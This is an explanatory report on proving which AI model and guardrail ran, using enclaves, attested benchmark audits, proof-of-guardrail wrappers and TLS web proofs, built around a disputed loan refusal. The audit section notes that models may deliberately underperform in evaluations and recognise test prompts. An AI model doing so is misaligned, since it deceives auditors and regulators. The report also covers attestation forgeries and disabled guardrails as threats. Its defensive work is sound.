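In tests on web tasks, each agent turn took on average 7% longer with Omega than with ordinary virtual machines, and 36% longer than with containers, a lighter form of isolation. Omega was 5% to 20% faster than giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine. These figures leave out the time Omega takes to calculate measurements, so the real overhead is higher, especially on an application's first run.

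### Hours after the check

Suppose the lender's server passed an attestation at 9:00 and the agent declined application 118 at 16:00. The attestation shows what the machine had loaded by 9:00. It can also limit what the machine loads later, if the approved software checks everything it loads. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology Omega uses, describes a chain of such checks. The kernel measures a single hash that covers the whole file system, and a Linux feature called dm-verity then verifies blocks of data from the disk. If somebody replaces a program on that disk at noon, the verification fails.

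This doesn't protect a program that is already running. An intruder who exploits a bug in an approved program can change it in memory without touching the disk, and SEV-SNP isn't designed to stop such exploits. Many deployments also lack the full chain. According to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), the most basic attestations of confidential virtual machines cover only the initial launch. *PS-UIE* (2026) lists changes that can happen after launch, including new kernel modules, services and executable code.

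A fresh quote at 16:00 can still contain old measurements, so a repeated attestation has to repeat the measurements too. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a draft by Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), describes how this could work. The machine gathers evidence at a set interval about the hardware and firmware, the software image, and the running kernel and programs. Whoever relies on the result can also request an immediate check.

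Under the draft, a machine that stops reporting for twice the set interval automatically fails and loses its trusted status. After a restart, it must complete a full new attestation because earlier results no longer count.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network in which each confidential virtual machine already attests to its state about every 72 minutes. If the network followed the draft's recommendation for machines that stop reporting, such a machine could keep its trusted status for up to 144 minutes.

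A server can pass two checks and still have run a different model between them. If it passed at 15:30 and 16:42, the lender could have loaded the cheaper model at 15:45 and put version 4 back at 16:30. A check of only what is in memory at 16:42 would miss this. A TPM register would reveal the swap if a measured program had sent the chip the hash of every weights file it loaded, because no later measurement can remove an earlier one. Unannounced checks would also make the swap riskier for the lender.

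Measuring a large model repeatedly takes a lot of computation. Spina and colleagues note that weights can exceed 100 gigabytes, and they avoid hashing them at start-up. Instead, the operator encrypts the stored weights in a way that reveals any alteration during decryption. This check happens at loading time, so it wouldn't detect a later change to the weights in memory. Spina and colleagues also warn that measurement may miss Python code that an AI system fetches while it runs, and they recommend monitoring the behaviour of such programs as well.

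In this design, the software that judges the evidence runs inside the enclave or next to it and sends out only signed verdicts. This avoids exporting private data or gigabytes of memory contents. But the oracle no longer sees the measurements, so it also has to establish that a trustworthy component measured the judging software first.

Some decisions need a more recent check than others. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) examines systems that communicate with vehicles, where the allowed response time depends on the physical situation at that moment. Loan decisions are rarely so urgent. At Omega's reported speed, attesting the model again before each decision would add about 16 seconds.

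## Safety benchmarks run inside a secure enclave

An Omega report can show that the lender's server loaded version 4, but not how that model treats people. For that, the applicant's lawyer has to trust the audit firm's behavioural test results. The firm may have tested a different model, or somebody may have changed the score afterwards. If the test runs inside an enclave, she can check for both problems.

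*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind for a model supplier and an auditor who distrust each other. The supplier won't share the weights because they are valuable, and the auditor won't share the test questions because the supplier could use them to cheat, for example by training the model on the answers. Both instead send their files to an enclave, which runs the test and publishes a signed result.

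### Prepare, audit and inference

Each of the system's three protocols begins the same way. An enclave starts from a public software image, generates a key pair and publishes an attestation of the image and the public key. Anyone can rebuild the image and compare its hash. The supplier and the auditor check the attestation before they encrypt their files for the enclave, so only the program they have approved can decrypt them.

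The prepare protocol is optional and helps when the model is too large for the audit enclave. The supplier sends the full model to an enclave that compresses it by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. The enclave hashes both versions, encrypts and returns the compressed one, and attests that it came from the full one.

In the audit protocol, the supplier sends the compressed model and the auditor sends the test program and data. The enclave runs them in a sandbox, which keeps hostile code from interfering with the rest of the enclave. The test program returns a single overall score, which the enclave publishes in a transparency log with an attestation.

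In the inference protocol, a new enclave downloads the two earlier attestations and includes them in its own. The supplier loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match. A user can then send an encrypted prompt. The reply comes back with an attestation covering the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit score.

```
prepare:    full model               ->  compressed model
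audit:      compressed model + test  ->  score
inference:  full model + prompt      ->  reply, with the score
```

Suppose the lender's agent runs in such an enclave and declines application 118. The lawyer starts with the attestation of the refusal, which contains the full model's hash. The prepare attestation links that hash to the compressed model, and the audit attestation links the compressed model to a test and a score. If everything matches, she knows the refusal came from a model whose compressed version earned that score.

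One of these links is weaker in the pseudocode than in the text, which describes the audit attestation as binding the score to the model and the test. In the pseudocode, the enclave attests only the hashes of the model and the test and publishes the score separately, so someone who controlled the enclave's network connection could replace the score without invalidating a signature. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), a separate design with nearly the same name, avoids this by including the verdict in the signed data.

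The inference protocol also does not ensure that the evidence is complete. Each reply has its own attestation, and no chain links the attestations, so the lender could still run the agent several times and hand over only the refusal.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's enclaves for cloud customers. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice knowledge questions; XSum, which requires short summaries; and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model without an enclave on two ordinary machines, and an uncompressed version on a graphics chip (GPU).

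| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | Same hourly price, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 4 cores | 4 cores | 8 cores | NVIDIA L40S |
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
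| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that their system cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. The first figure matches the table, which lists $5.80 for the enclave and $2.61 for an ordinary processor. The second doesn't, because 21.7 is the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the GPU's $0.12. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. It was also about 110 times slower, so 100,000 tokens (pieces of text about four characters long in these tests) would take around 15 hours instead of eight minutes.

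The enclave's protection explains little of this gap. With the same number of cores, the enclave was about 10% slower than an ordinary program. It cost more than twice as much per token mainly because it needed a larger machine and used only half of that machine's cores. The rest of the gap is because this type of enclave can't use a GPU.

An audit needs to run only once for each model and test, so a supplier might accept this overhead. The inference protocol, however, applies to every reply. A 500-token explanation of a refusal would cost about three cents, but the applicant would wait four and a half minutes for it.

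Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation of an audit of the full one, but the prepare attestation shows only that the compressed model was made from the full one. The compressed model scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower on MMLU than the full model did on the GPU, although the GPU run also used a different context size, the amount of text the model can take in at once. A lawyer who saw only the attested score wouldn't know whether the full model scored higher or lower, or by how much.

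### Confidential GPUs in 2025 and 2026

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version on GPUs with enclave support could reduce the overhead to about 5× compared with ordinary GPU inference. Measurements of such GPUs show much smaller losses, but none includes the audit protocol. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that confidential mode on NVIDIA's H100 reduced throughput, measured in tokens per second, by 4% to 8%. The loss shrank with more simultaneous requests and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend on the newer H200.

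*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses of speed, at 17.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% for a 30-billion-parameter one. These percentages are relative to the slower, confidential speed. Relative to the ordinary speed, the losses are about 15% and 17%. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token.

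Software settings may explain part of the disagreement. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report losses of 1% to 3% on the B200 with well-chosen settings, but 30% to 40% with standard software. Each instruction to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because it had to pass through an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test that sent about 181 instructions per step, a step took 2.41 times as long as normal. Bundling the instructions reduced this to 1.04 times. They didn't measure start-up or attestation time. Both work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing.

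Model size is also less of an obstacle than it was in 2025, when Schnabl and colleagues wrote that confidential computing didn't support several GPUs at once. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 229 billion parameters across four and eight GPUs. An auditor with such hardware could often test the full model instead of a compressed version.

### What an attested score leaves open

Imamura writes that an enclave's verdict means that "this audit, under this configuration, produced these results". It doesn't mean that the model passed every audit. A supplier can run many audits and publish only the good results. It could even repeat a single test and publish the best score. The same compressed Llama model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on MMLU in three runs, a spread that Schnabl and colleagues attribute to random sampling. In their protocol, the enclave publishes its first attestation before it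 receives a model, so an abandoned run leaves no record of whose model it was.

Imamura recommends that relying parties specify the audits they require instead of accepting whatever a supplier presents. For example, a regulator could name the test and its settings in advance. It would also have to limit the number of attempts or require the supplier to publish all of them.

An attestation can't make a benchmark valid. MMLU measures general knowledge, so a high score doesn't show how a model treats loan applicants. The toxicity rate in the prototype is the share of replies that a second, smaller model classified as toxic, so it includes that model's mistakes. A model that never answered would get a perfect toxicity score. When Schnabl and colleagues compressed Llama to 2 bits per weight, it gave usable answers to fewer MMLU questions but produced 10 toxic replies in 500, compared with 12 for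 the 4-bit version. That difference is too small to be meaningful, but the toxicity rate did not reflect the drop in usable answers.

The lawyer may not be able to judge the test herself. Schnabl and colleagues keep the questions secret to prevent cheating, so she would have only a hash and the assurance of the auditor and regulator who agreed on the test. Imamura makes the audit settings public, which helps her assess them. But if those settings included the questions, a supplier could train its model to answer them.

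Even a good test covers only how the model behaves during the test. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations as a problem with existing audits, but their system doesn't solve it. The enclave can establish that the same weights produced both the test answers and the response to the user. Those weights may still respond differently to different inputs, and benchmark prompts can be easy to recognise. For example, the prototype's MMLU prompt ends with an instruction in capital letters to answer only A, B, C or D, which makes it easy to distinguish from a loan application.

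### When a valid signature is false

Every attestation in this system depends on the hardware vendor. In the prototype, that vendor is Amazon, which also runs the data centre. The supplier and the auditor both have to trust Amazon, though they don't have to trust each other.

Researchers have broken the attestation guarantees of other commercial enclaves. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers with physical access to the machines used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with those keys could sign a report for a program that never ran. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes Mior, an attack that requires control of the server's low-level software. In a lab test on an AMD processor, a team from ETH Zurich used it to make a malicious virtual machine produce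 signed reports that described a harmless one.

An oracle can't detect such a forgery from the report, because the signature is valid, the certificates lead back to the chip maker, and the forger chose measurements that match. A forger could attach any benchmark score. The oracle's verdict therefore holds only if nobody has broken the platform. The oracle should report this condition to the relying party, along with the processor and firmware that produced the report and, if known, who has physical access to the machine.

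*AMD SEV-SNP* argues that the physical attacks confirm the technology's design assumptions, which already require trust in whoever hosts the machine. This fairly describes what AMD promises, but it doesn't help the applicant's lawyer when the lender hosts the machine. Schnabl and colleagues include physical attackers in their threat model and rely on isolation and memory encryption to stop them, but TEE.fail shows that memory encryption isn't enough on the chips it affects. Governments may want to use such audits for the most powerful AI systems, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that the hardware might then have to withstand attacks by states.

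### Firmware updates and revocation

Chip makers can fix some flaws with new firmware. The attestation report includes the firmware version, so the oracle can reject machines that haven't installed the fix. AMD's security notice *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the minimum version an oracle should accept for each affected server processor family. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists the recovery steps for each flaw in its chips.

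A fix can come out long before its announcement. AMD released the fix for the newest processors in that notice on 26 November 2025 but didn't publish the notice until 14 April 2026. Until then, an oracle had no public notice showing that it should reject the older version. The Mior attack, by contrast, became public before the full fix was available. The Hacker News reported on 13 November 2026 that AMD had dated one part of the fix August and planned to send another to server makers in December.

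Once a chip maker revokes a vulnerable version, results signed under it no longer pass verification. Imamura proposes running the audit again on an updated machine. This works for a benchmark, because the weights and the test still exist, but not for the refusal of application 118, which happened once, in January. If the chip maker revokes that version in March, the lawyer can't tell from the attestation alone whether the refusal was forged.

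Firmware updates are a less reliable answer to physical attacks. Intel (2025) treats two earlier physical attacks as outside what its memory encryption protects against, and doesn't plan to list them as official vulnerabilities. It does recommend an optional integrity feature on newer chips that gives some protection against one of them. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the TEE.fail attack. AMD also excludes physical attacks, but its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers fixes for one of them as an extra precaution.

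### Physical custody

If the hardware can't withstand a physical attack, someone trustworthy has to keep attackers away from it. Intel advises relying parties to find out how well a platform is physically protected. Imamura recommends that a neutral third party host the audit enclaves, such as a cloud company with tightly controlled data centres. In the loan case, the lender would have to move its agent out of its own building.

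The lawyer would still need evidence that it had done so, because an ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) combine the enclave's quote with a second one from a TPM that the data centre's operator has certified. Matching measurements in the two quotes tie the enclave to a machine in that data centre. They built a version on Intel servers in Google's cloud.

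The operator then becomes another party the lawyer has to trust. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose more in reputation and revenue by attacking its own machines than it could gain. This seems reasonable for a dispute over one loan, but less convincing if a government can compel the company to cooperate or if the company is testing its own AI model.

### Attestations from several vendors

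Schnabl and colleagues suggest running every step on enclaves from several vendors, so that each party can later choose which attestation to trust. For stronger assurance, an oracle could require all the attestations to agree. For example, if an attacker had a 5% chance of breaking each of two platforms, and the two chances were independent, the chance of forging both attestations would be 0.25%.

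Independence is doubtful, however, because Intel and AMD exclude some of the same physical attacks from their threat models, so one attacker with access to both machines might break both. The oracle would also need a tolerance for differences between the scores, because the same model's score can vary by several points between runs.

Adding a second vendor weakens confidentiality. Every enclave needs its own copy of the weights and the test data, so an attacker has to break only one enclave to steal both. With the same 5% chance of a break per vendor, the chance of a leak rises from 5% with one vendor to 9.75% with two. For an open model such as Llama, only the auditor's questions are at risk, and the auditor can write new ones. A supplier with secret weights can't replace them so easily, so it has good reason to refuse a second vendor.

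## Proving that a guardrail ran

An audit tests a model before it goes into use. Many operators also run a guardrail, a filter that checks an agent's messages while the agent works and can block unsafe replies and tool calls. Suppose the lender advertises that a published guardrail checks everything its agent tells applicants. The applicant's lawyer can download the guardrail and read its code, but she can't see whether the lender runs it. The lender may have switched it off to save money. The lender also won't show her the agent, because it treats the agent's instructions as a trade secret.

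In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) propose a way for the lender to prove that the guardrail ran without revealing the agent. Most of them work at Sahara AI, which develops technology for AI agents. They warn that proving the guardrail ran doesn't prove safety, and their own test results show how large the difference can be.

### A public wrapper around a private agent

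The enclave starts from a public program, the wrapper, which contains the guardrail and its settings. The platform measures the wrapper as it loads. Only afterwards does the developer load the private agent, which the wrapper treats as secret input. For each message, the wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail and requests an attestation:

```
m = H(wrapper)           measured at start-up, before the agent loads
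r = wrapper(x, agent)    x is the user's message, r is the reply
d = H(x, r)              signed together with m
```

The hash d is ordinary output binding. Jin and colleagues add the division between public and private code. The wrapper has to be public because m identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that a developer can prove that some private program ran, but the attestation alone can't prove that the program has a particular property. Publishing the wrapper is enough here because everything the agent receives or sends has to pass through it.

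The measurement m doesn't depend on the agent, so the lender can replace the agent at any time without changing m. The lawyer could learn that the guardrail checked the message refusing application 118, but not whether version 4 wrote it.

The survey also describes a way to examine the private part. A language model inside an enclave could read the agent's code and publish a score for known flaws without the code ever leaving the enclave. But the lawyer would then need to know how good that model is at finding flaws.

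### What the user checks

The project's web page, Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, illustrates the problem with a fictional investment assistant. Its developer advertises fact-checked replies but has turned the fact-checker off and told the assistant to promote the company's own stock. A user who asks for an attestation can detect the missing fact-checker in three steps, without contacting the developer again:

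1. Check that the signature on the attestation leads back to the platform's root certificate, here Amazon's.
2. Compare the measurement with the one expected for the public wrapper.
3. Hash the message and the reply, and compare the result with the hash in the attestation.

Jin and colleagues simulated a different kind of tampering for each step, changing a byte of the attestation 100 times, a line of the guardrail's code 10 times and the reply 100 times. The checks detected every change. These trials confirm that the signatures and hashes work as designed, but they didn't test whether the guardrail stops unsafe replies.

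Unlike the full design, the demonstration on the messaging service Telegram produces an attestation that covers the reply but not the user's message. A developer could therefore reuse a general reply such as "You don't meet our criteria" as the answer to a different question. The user can compare the signed time in the attestation with the time of the conversation. In the full design, she could also include a random number in her message to act as a nonce.

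The attested text also arrives in a separate field from the chat message. A matching hash shows only that the field is intact, so the user has to compare its text with the message she received.

Each proof covers one reply. Users usually reach the agent through an account the developer runs, so the developer could answer some of them with an agent that has no guardrail.

### Computing the expected measurement

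For step 2, the user needs a reference value that doesn't rely on the developer's claims. In principle, anyone can download the wrapper's source code, build the enclave image and read the measurements. Amazon's build tool prints three measurements. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, PCR0 covers the whole image, PCR1 the operating system kernel and start-up files, and PCR2 the application.

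The project page tells users to check PCR2. But a developer could change the kernel, which controls how the application runs, without changing PCR2. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, recommends checking all three values. An enclave in debug mode reports only zeros, so a user should never accept zeros as a reference value.

The rebuilt image also has to match the developer's bit for bit. Amazon's tool makes enclave images from Docker images, a common way to package software, and rebuilding a Docker image rarely produces an identical copy. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) sampled 2,000 public software projects and could build an image for 1,123 of them. Only 2.7% of those produced identical images on a second build. Standardising the timestamps made another 18.6% identical, but the remaining 78.7% still differed. Common causes were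 leftover logs and caches, and instructions that fetch the newest version of a component.

A developer can avoid these problems with planning. AWS's *Establishing verifiable security* gives a worked example that fixes the version of every component and removes timestamps, so anyone who follows it should get the same measurements. Amazon's tool still adds some ready-made files. In 2024, Trail of Bits compared copies of two of these files from three Amazon sources and found that no two copies matched. A user of this system already has to trust Amazon, so the mismatch is a smaller problem than an image she can't rebuild at all.

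The project page also lets the user compute the measurement from an image that the developer has released. A match shows that the enclave runs that image, but not that the image was built from the public code. The user is then relying on the developer again, unless someone independent has rebuilt the image and published the result.

Someone also has to read the code, which is easier if the program is short. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the critical part of their enclave program to 851 lines. They planted ten faults in it and asked two commercial coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other all ten. The image that Jin and colleagues use includes a Linux kernel, Node.js, Python and other libraries, so reviewing all of it would be much more work.

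### Speed and cost on OpenClaw

Jin and colleagues built their prototype around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and answer messages on its owner's behalf. The wrapper runs a small server between the agent and its language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The agent has no other connection to a model, so the server can apply the guardrail to every input, tool call and output.

They tested two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki extracts factual claims from a reply and checks them by searching the web. The table gives average times in seconds.

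| Step | In the enclave | Without an enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a reply, toxicity test | 2.83 | 2.05 | 38.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 | 0.42 | 29.7% |
| Writing a reply, factual questions | 2.41 | 1.93 | 24.8% |
| Loki check | 20.41 | 15.96 | 27.8% |

Jin and colleagues attribute the increases to encryption and to the extra network steps that an enclave requires. They report an average of 34%, which matches the two increases from the toxicity test, but all four average 30%. The times also varied widely between messages, so the percentages are rough. Producing an attestation added about 0.1 seconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. Loki takes about 16 seconds even without an enclave, so the guardrail delays fact-checked replies far more than proving that it ran does.

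The enclave needed a server that costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw. That is about $140 a month instead of $8, before any charges for the language models. It costs more mainly because the enclave has to hold its entire system in memory, which requires a larger machine.

The prototype answers in seconds, whereas the audited model that Schnabl and colleagues ran on the same type of enclave would need minutes for a long reply. The prototype is faster because Jin and colleagues run the language models outside the enclave, including Llama Guard 3, which the wrapper reaches through a service called OpenRouter. The measurement therefore covers the code that requests a verdict and acts on it, but not the model that produces the verdict. If the service switched to a weaker model, m would stay the same. Jin and colleagues write that users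 can confirm "the exact guardrail", which is too strong for this set-up, although they also say that each user must decide whether to trust the outside services.

Sahara AI has released the software as ClawGuard. Jin, in *ClawGuard*, calls it a research prototype and not a finished production system.

### A guardrail can run and still fail

Jin and colleagues also measured how often the two guardrails were right. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe texts in their test, and 41% of the texts it flagged were safe. Loki caught 81% of the false claims but also rejected 39% of the true ones. An attestation would have been just as valid for a wrong verdict as for a right one.

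How much a user can infer from a pass also depends on how common unsafe texts were to begin with. If *u* is the unsafe share before the check, then:

```
unsafe share after = u × miss / (u × miss + (1 − u) × (1 − false alarm))
```

Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe texts and flagged 11% of the safe ones. The published figures imply that about 23% of the test texts were unsafe. Of the texts that passed the check, 13% were unsafe. If only 1% had been unsafe at the start, the share after the check would have been about 0.5%, so the guardrail would have cut the share by roughly half in both cases.

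A malicious developer can also make the guardrail ineffective while every attestation remains valid. Jin and colleagues therefore say that nobody should interpret or advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. Their company, Sahara AI, is less careful in its publicity. The headline of its article *Every AI Company Says Their Agents Are Safe* continues with "Now You Can Verify It", although the article itself repeats the warning.

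The wrapper must not contain flaws that let the agent get around the guardrail, for example by running its own commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part to prompts and other text that can't run as code. This would rule out agents whose developers want to keep their own tools secret.

They advise users to accept proofs only for guardrails and wrappers that count as best practice. They expect a community of researchers to decide what qualifies, because most users can't judge a guardrail from its code. The researchers would use shared benchmarks and the results of deliberate attempts to defeat each guardrail. In the loan case, a regulator could do this by naming acceptable guardrails for lenders. Until someone does, the lawyer can conclude from a valid proof that the lender didn't skip or replace the published wrapper when it produced this reply, but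 not that the reply was accurate or fair.

### Evidence about the guardrail's accuracy

To judge the guardrail as well, the lawyer would first need to know which model gave the verdict. That requires running the guardrail's model inside an enclave and including a hash of its weights in the evidence. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) does this in a design for regulators who test AI agents. A language model judges whether an agent's disclosures comply with privacy law, and a regulator can check that model's hash and test the model separately on sample cases.

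She would also need the guardrail's miss rate and false alarm rate on a named set of test cases, and the number of cases in the set. An accuracy score alone isn't enough, because a guardrail that passed every reply would be 99% accurate if 1% of replies were unsafe.

A guardrail's score also depends on the test. Jin and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.56 for detecting unsafe texts. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.66 for the same version on final replies in a newer benchmark. (The benchmark is unrelated to AgenTrust's record format of the same name.) The best of the 18 guardrails compared there, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 0.86. But 45% of the replies in this benchmark were unsafe, partly because two of the four models that wrote them had been altered to stop refusing harmful requests. A lender's agent would probably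 produce far fewer unsafe replies, and of different kinds, such as a wrong interest rate. The lawyer would need results on loan conversations, including some from testers who had studied the guardrail's public code and tried to defeat it.

An enclave could run these tests and link the signed results to a particular reply, as with attested benchmark scores. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a working general system for attesting properties of large language models and reports less than 11% overhead for common operations.

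Some guardrails need less of this evidence because they apply an exact rule. In KNOX, one check allows a tool call only if it matches the next step of an approved plan, and it made no errors in the tests. The language model that judged compliance with privacy law was less reliable. It blocked every forbidden disclosure by two of the agents but only 81.8% of those by a third, and it allowed between 90% and 96% of the permitted ones. If the lender's guardrail blocked any request for medical records, proof that it ran would nearly prove that it worked, provided that the rule covered every route to those records. No exact rule can determine whether an explanation to an applicant is misleading, so the lawyer would still need the error rates for a guardrail that checks explanations.

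## Agents that call models and services run by others

The guardrail prototype by Jin and colleagues couldn't attest to the outside models it called. Most agents have this gap because they reach their model through another company's API. If version 4 in the loan case were a model hosted by an outside provider, even a perfect attestation of the lender's server would contain nothing about that model. The applicant's lawyer would also need evidence of what the lender sent to the provider and what came back.

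VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), a framework from December 2025, attaches a proof to each of these exchanges. It protects against a dishonest host, the party that runs the agent's code, which could alter a prompt, replace a reply, or invent one without calling the model. VET assumes that the model provider and other outside services behave correctly. This suits the loan case, where the lawyer suspects the lender and not the provider.

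### The agent identity document

VET divides an agent into a core, which is the model that makes the decisions, and the tools it calls. Each run leaves an execution trace of what the core received, what it replied and what each tool returned. A verifier accepts an output only if it appears in a trace in which every step has a valid proof.

The agent identity document lists the proof that each component must supply. VET's developers built a trading agent called VeriTrade, whose document looks roughly like this:

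```
agent   VeriTrade
core    Claude Haiku 4.5, through Anthropic's API
        proof: web proof + the notary's public key
tool    market sentiment, through Polymarket's API
        proof: TEE proxy on Intel hardware + the enclave's public key
```

For a web proof, the document also identifies two small functions by their hashes. One turns the agent's text into a web request, and the other extracts the answer from the response. Specifying both functions by hash makes it harder for the host to add instructions to the request or take the answer from the wrong part of the response.

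The agent's ID is the hash of the whole document, so if the lender switched to a cheaper model, it would need a new document and the agent would get a new ID. As with any reference value, the ID helps the lawyer only if she knows which one the auditor approved.

The VET paper proves that the evidence for a whole trace is secure only against attackers that every component's proof can withstand. An attacker who broke the enclave could forge VeriTrade's market data, even if the proof of the model's reply remained sound.

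### How a web proof works

A saved copy of a web exchange can't prove to an outsider what the server sent. Under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind https, the client and server share the same secret keys after an opening handshake, and the server doesn't sign the data it then sends. The lender could therefore write a fake refusal and encrypt it exactly as the provider's server would have. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains that this can't be fixed afterwards, so a witness has to take part during the session.

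TLSNotary, an open-source protocol from a lab at the Ethereum Foundation, adds such a witness, called a notary. For application 118, it would work like this:

1. The lender's server connects to the model provider. The lender and the notary carry out the handshake together through multi-party computation, which lets two parties compute a result without showing each other their secrets. Neither holds the full session keys.
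2. The lender sends the application and receives the encrypted reply. The provider sees an ordinary connection.
3. The notary signs commitments, which work much like hashes, to the exchanged data and the server's identity.
4. Later, the lender shows the lawyer parts of the exchange. She checks them against the commitments, the notary's signature and the server's certificate.

The notary doesn't learn the prompt, the reply or which provider the lender contacted. The lender can hide its API password from the lawyer and still prove to her that the visible parts come from the real session, using a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact without revealing the data behind it. She should insist on seeing the model's name and the instructions, because hidden instructions could have told the model to decline.

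She also has to trust the notary, because a notary that colluded with the lender could sign for a session that never took place. TLSNotary suggests requiring attestations from several independent notaries. This works for a bank balance, which should be the same in each session. But a language model may answer differently each time, so two notaries could attest to two different decisions. Splitting the notary's job among several parties would avoid this. VET lists that as an option, but TLSNotary wrote in June 2026 that it wasn't yet practical.

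Finding a suitable notary has also become harder. The public notary that VET's developers tested has shut down, according to TLSNotary's *Notary Server (Deprecated)*, and the TLSNotary project no longer includes notary server software. TLSNotary released its first beta on 14 November 2026. Earlier that year it supported only TLS 1.2, an older version of the protocol, so this kind of proof would not have worked with a provider that accepted only TLS 1.3. The PSE lab's roadmap, *TLSNotary*, listed work on TLS 1.3 as paused.

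### Web proofs compared with proxies

A TEE proxy is an enclave that sits between the agent and the outside service. It makes the request, receives the reply and signs a record of both, and the enclave's attestation identifies the program it ran to do this. The agent needs no notary, but the enclave handles both the request and the reply in plain text, including any passwords.

TLSNotary has its own proxy mode, which needs no enclave. According to TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026), the notary forwards the encrypted traffic without being able to read it. The lender then proves in zero knowledge that it knows the secret behind the session keys and that those keys match the handshake the notary saw. The notary also checks the authentication tag on each piece of data from the server.

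| | Web proof | TLSNotary's proxy mode | TEE proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who connects to the provider | The agent's host | The notary | The enclave |
| Who else can read the exchange | Nobody | Nobody | The program in the enclave |
| What a dishonest host needs to forge a reply | A colluding notary | A colluding notary, or control of the network between the notary and the provider | A broken enclave or a flaw in its program |

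VET treats trust in a notary as a weaker assumption than trust in an enclave, partly because many organisations could act as notaries. The assumption is weaker for privacy, since the notary can't read the exchange, but it is doubtful that it is weaker for forgery. A single dishonest notary operator can sign anything, whereas a dishonest enclave operator must first defeat the hardware.

The TLSNotary team concedes this point in *Where does your trust live?* (2026), which discusses a payment service called Peer. Peer used to hold the only notary key itself. It then moved its checks to an Amazon enclave, which cut the time they take from about thirty seconds to under one. The team accepts that this made payments harder to forge, but objects that users' login credentials are now decrypted inside the enclave, where a successful attack could expose them. The team says it isn't neutral and would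 prefer Peer to keep using web proofs. It also proposes running the notary inside an enclave. The host would then have to break the enclave to forge a session, and the notary still couldn't read the exchange.

### One trade by VeriTrade

VeriTrade gets prices from CoinGecko, a market data service, and measures sentiment with data from Polymarket, a prediction market. Both requests go through a TEE proxy because the data is public. The call to Claude Haiku 4.5 contains an API key and possibly a private prompt, so the developers chose a web proof for it.

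Suppose the market data shows a price of $3,000 and Claude replies that the agent should sell. The host submits the trade to CoW Swap, a decentralised exchange, together with the execution trace. A verifier can then work through the decision:

1. Hash the identity document and compare the result with the agent's ID.
2. Check the enclave's signature on the market data.
3. Check the notary's signature on the model call and confirm that the server was Anthropic's.
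4. Confirm that the request follows from the signed market data under the function in the identity document.
5. Extract the decision from Claude's reply and compare it with the trade.

Step 4 would fail if the host had changed the price to $2,000 before calling Claude, and step 5 would fail if Claude had replied "hold" and the host had sold anyway. The published excerpt of the identity document contains the enclave's public key but no platform measurement, so the verifier would also need an attestation linking that key to the approved proxy program for step 2.

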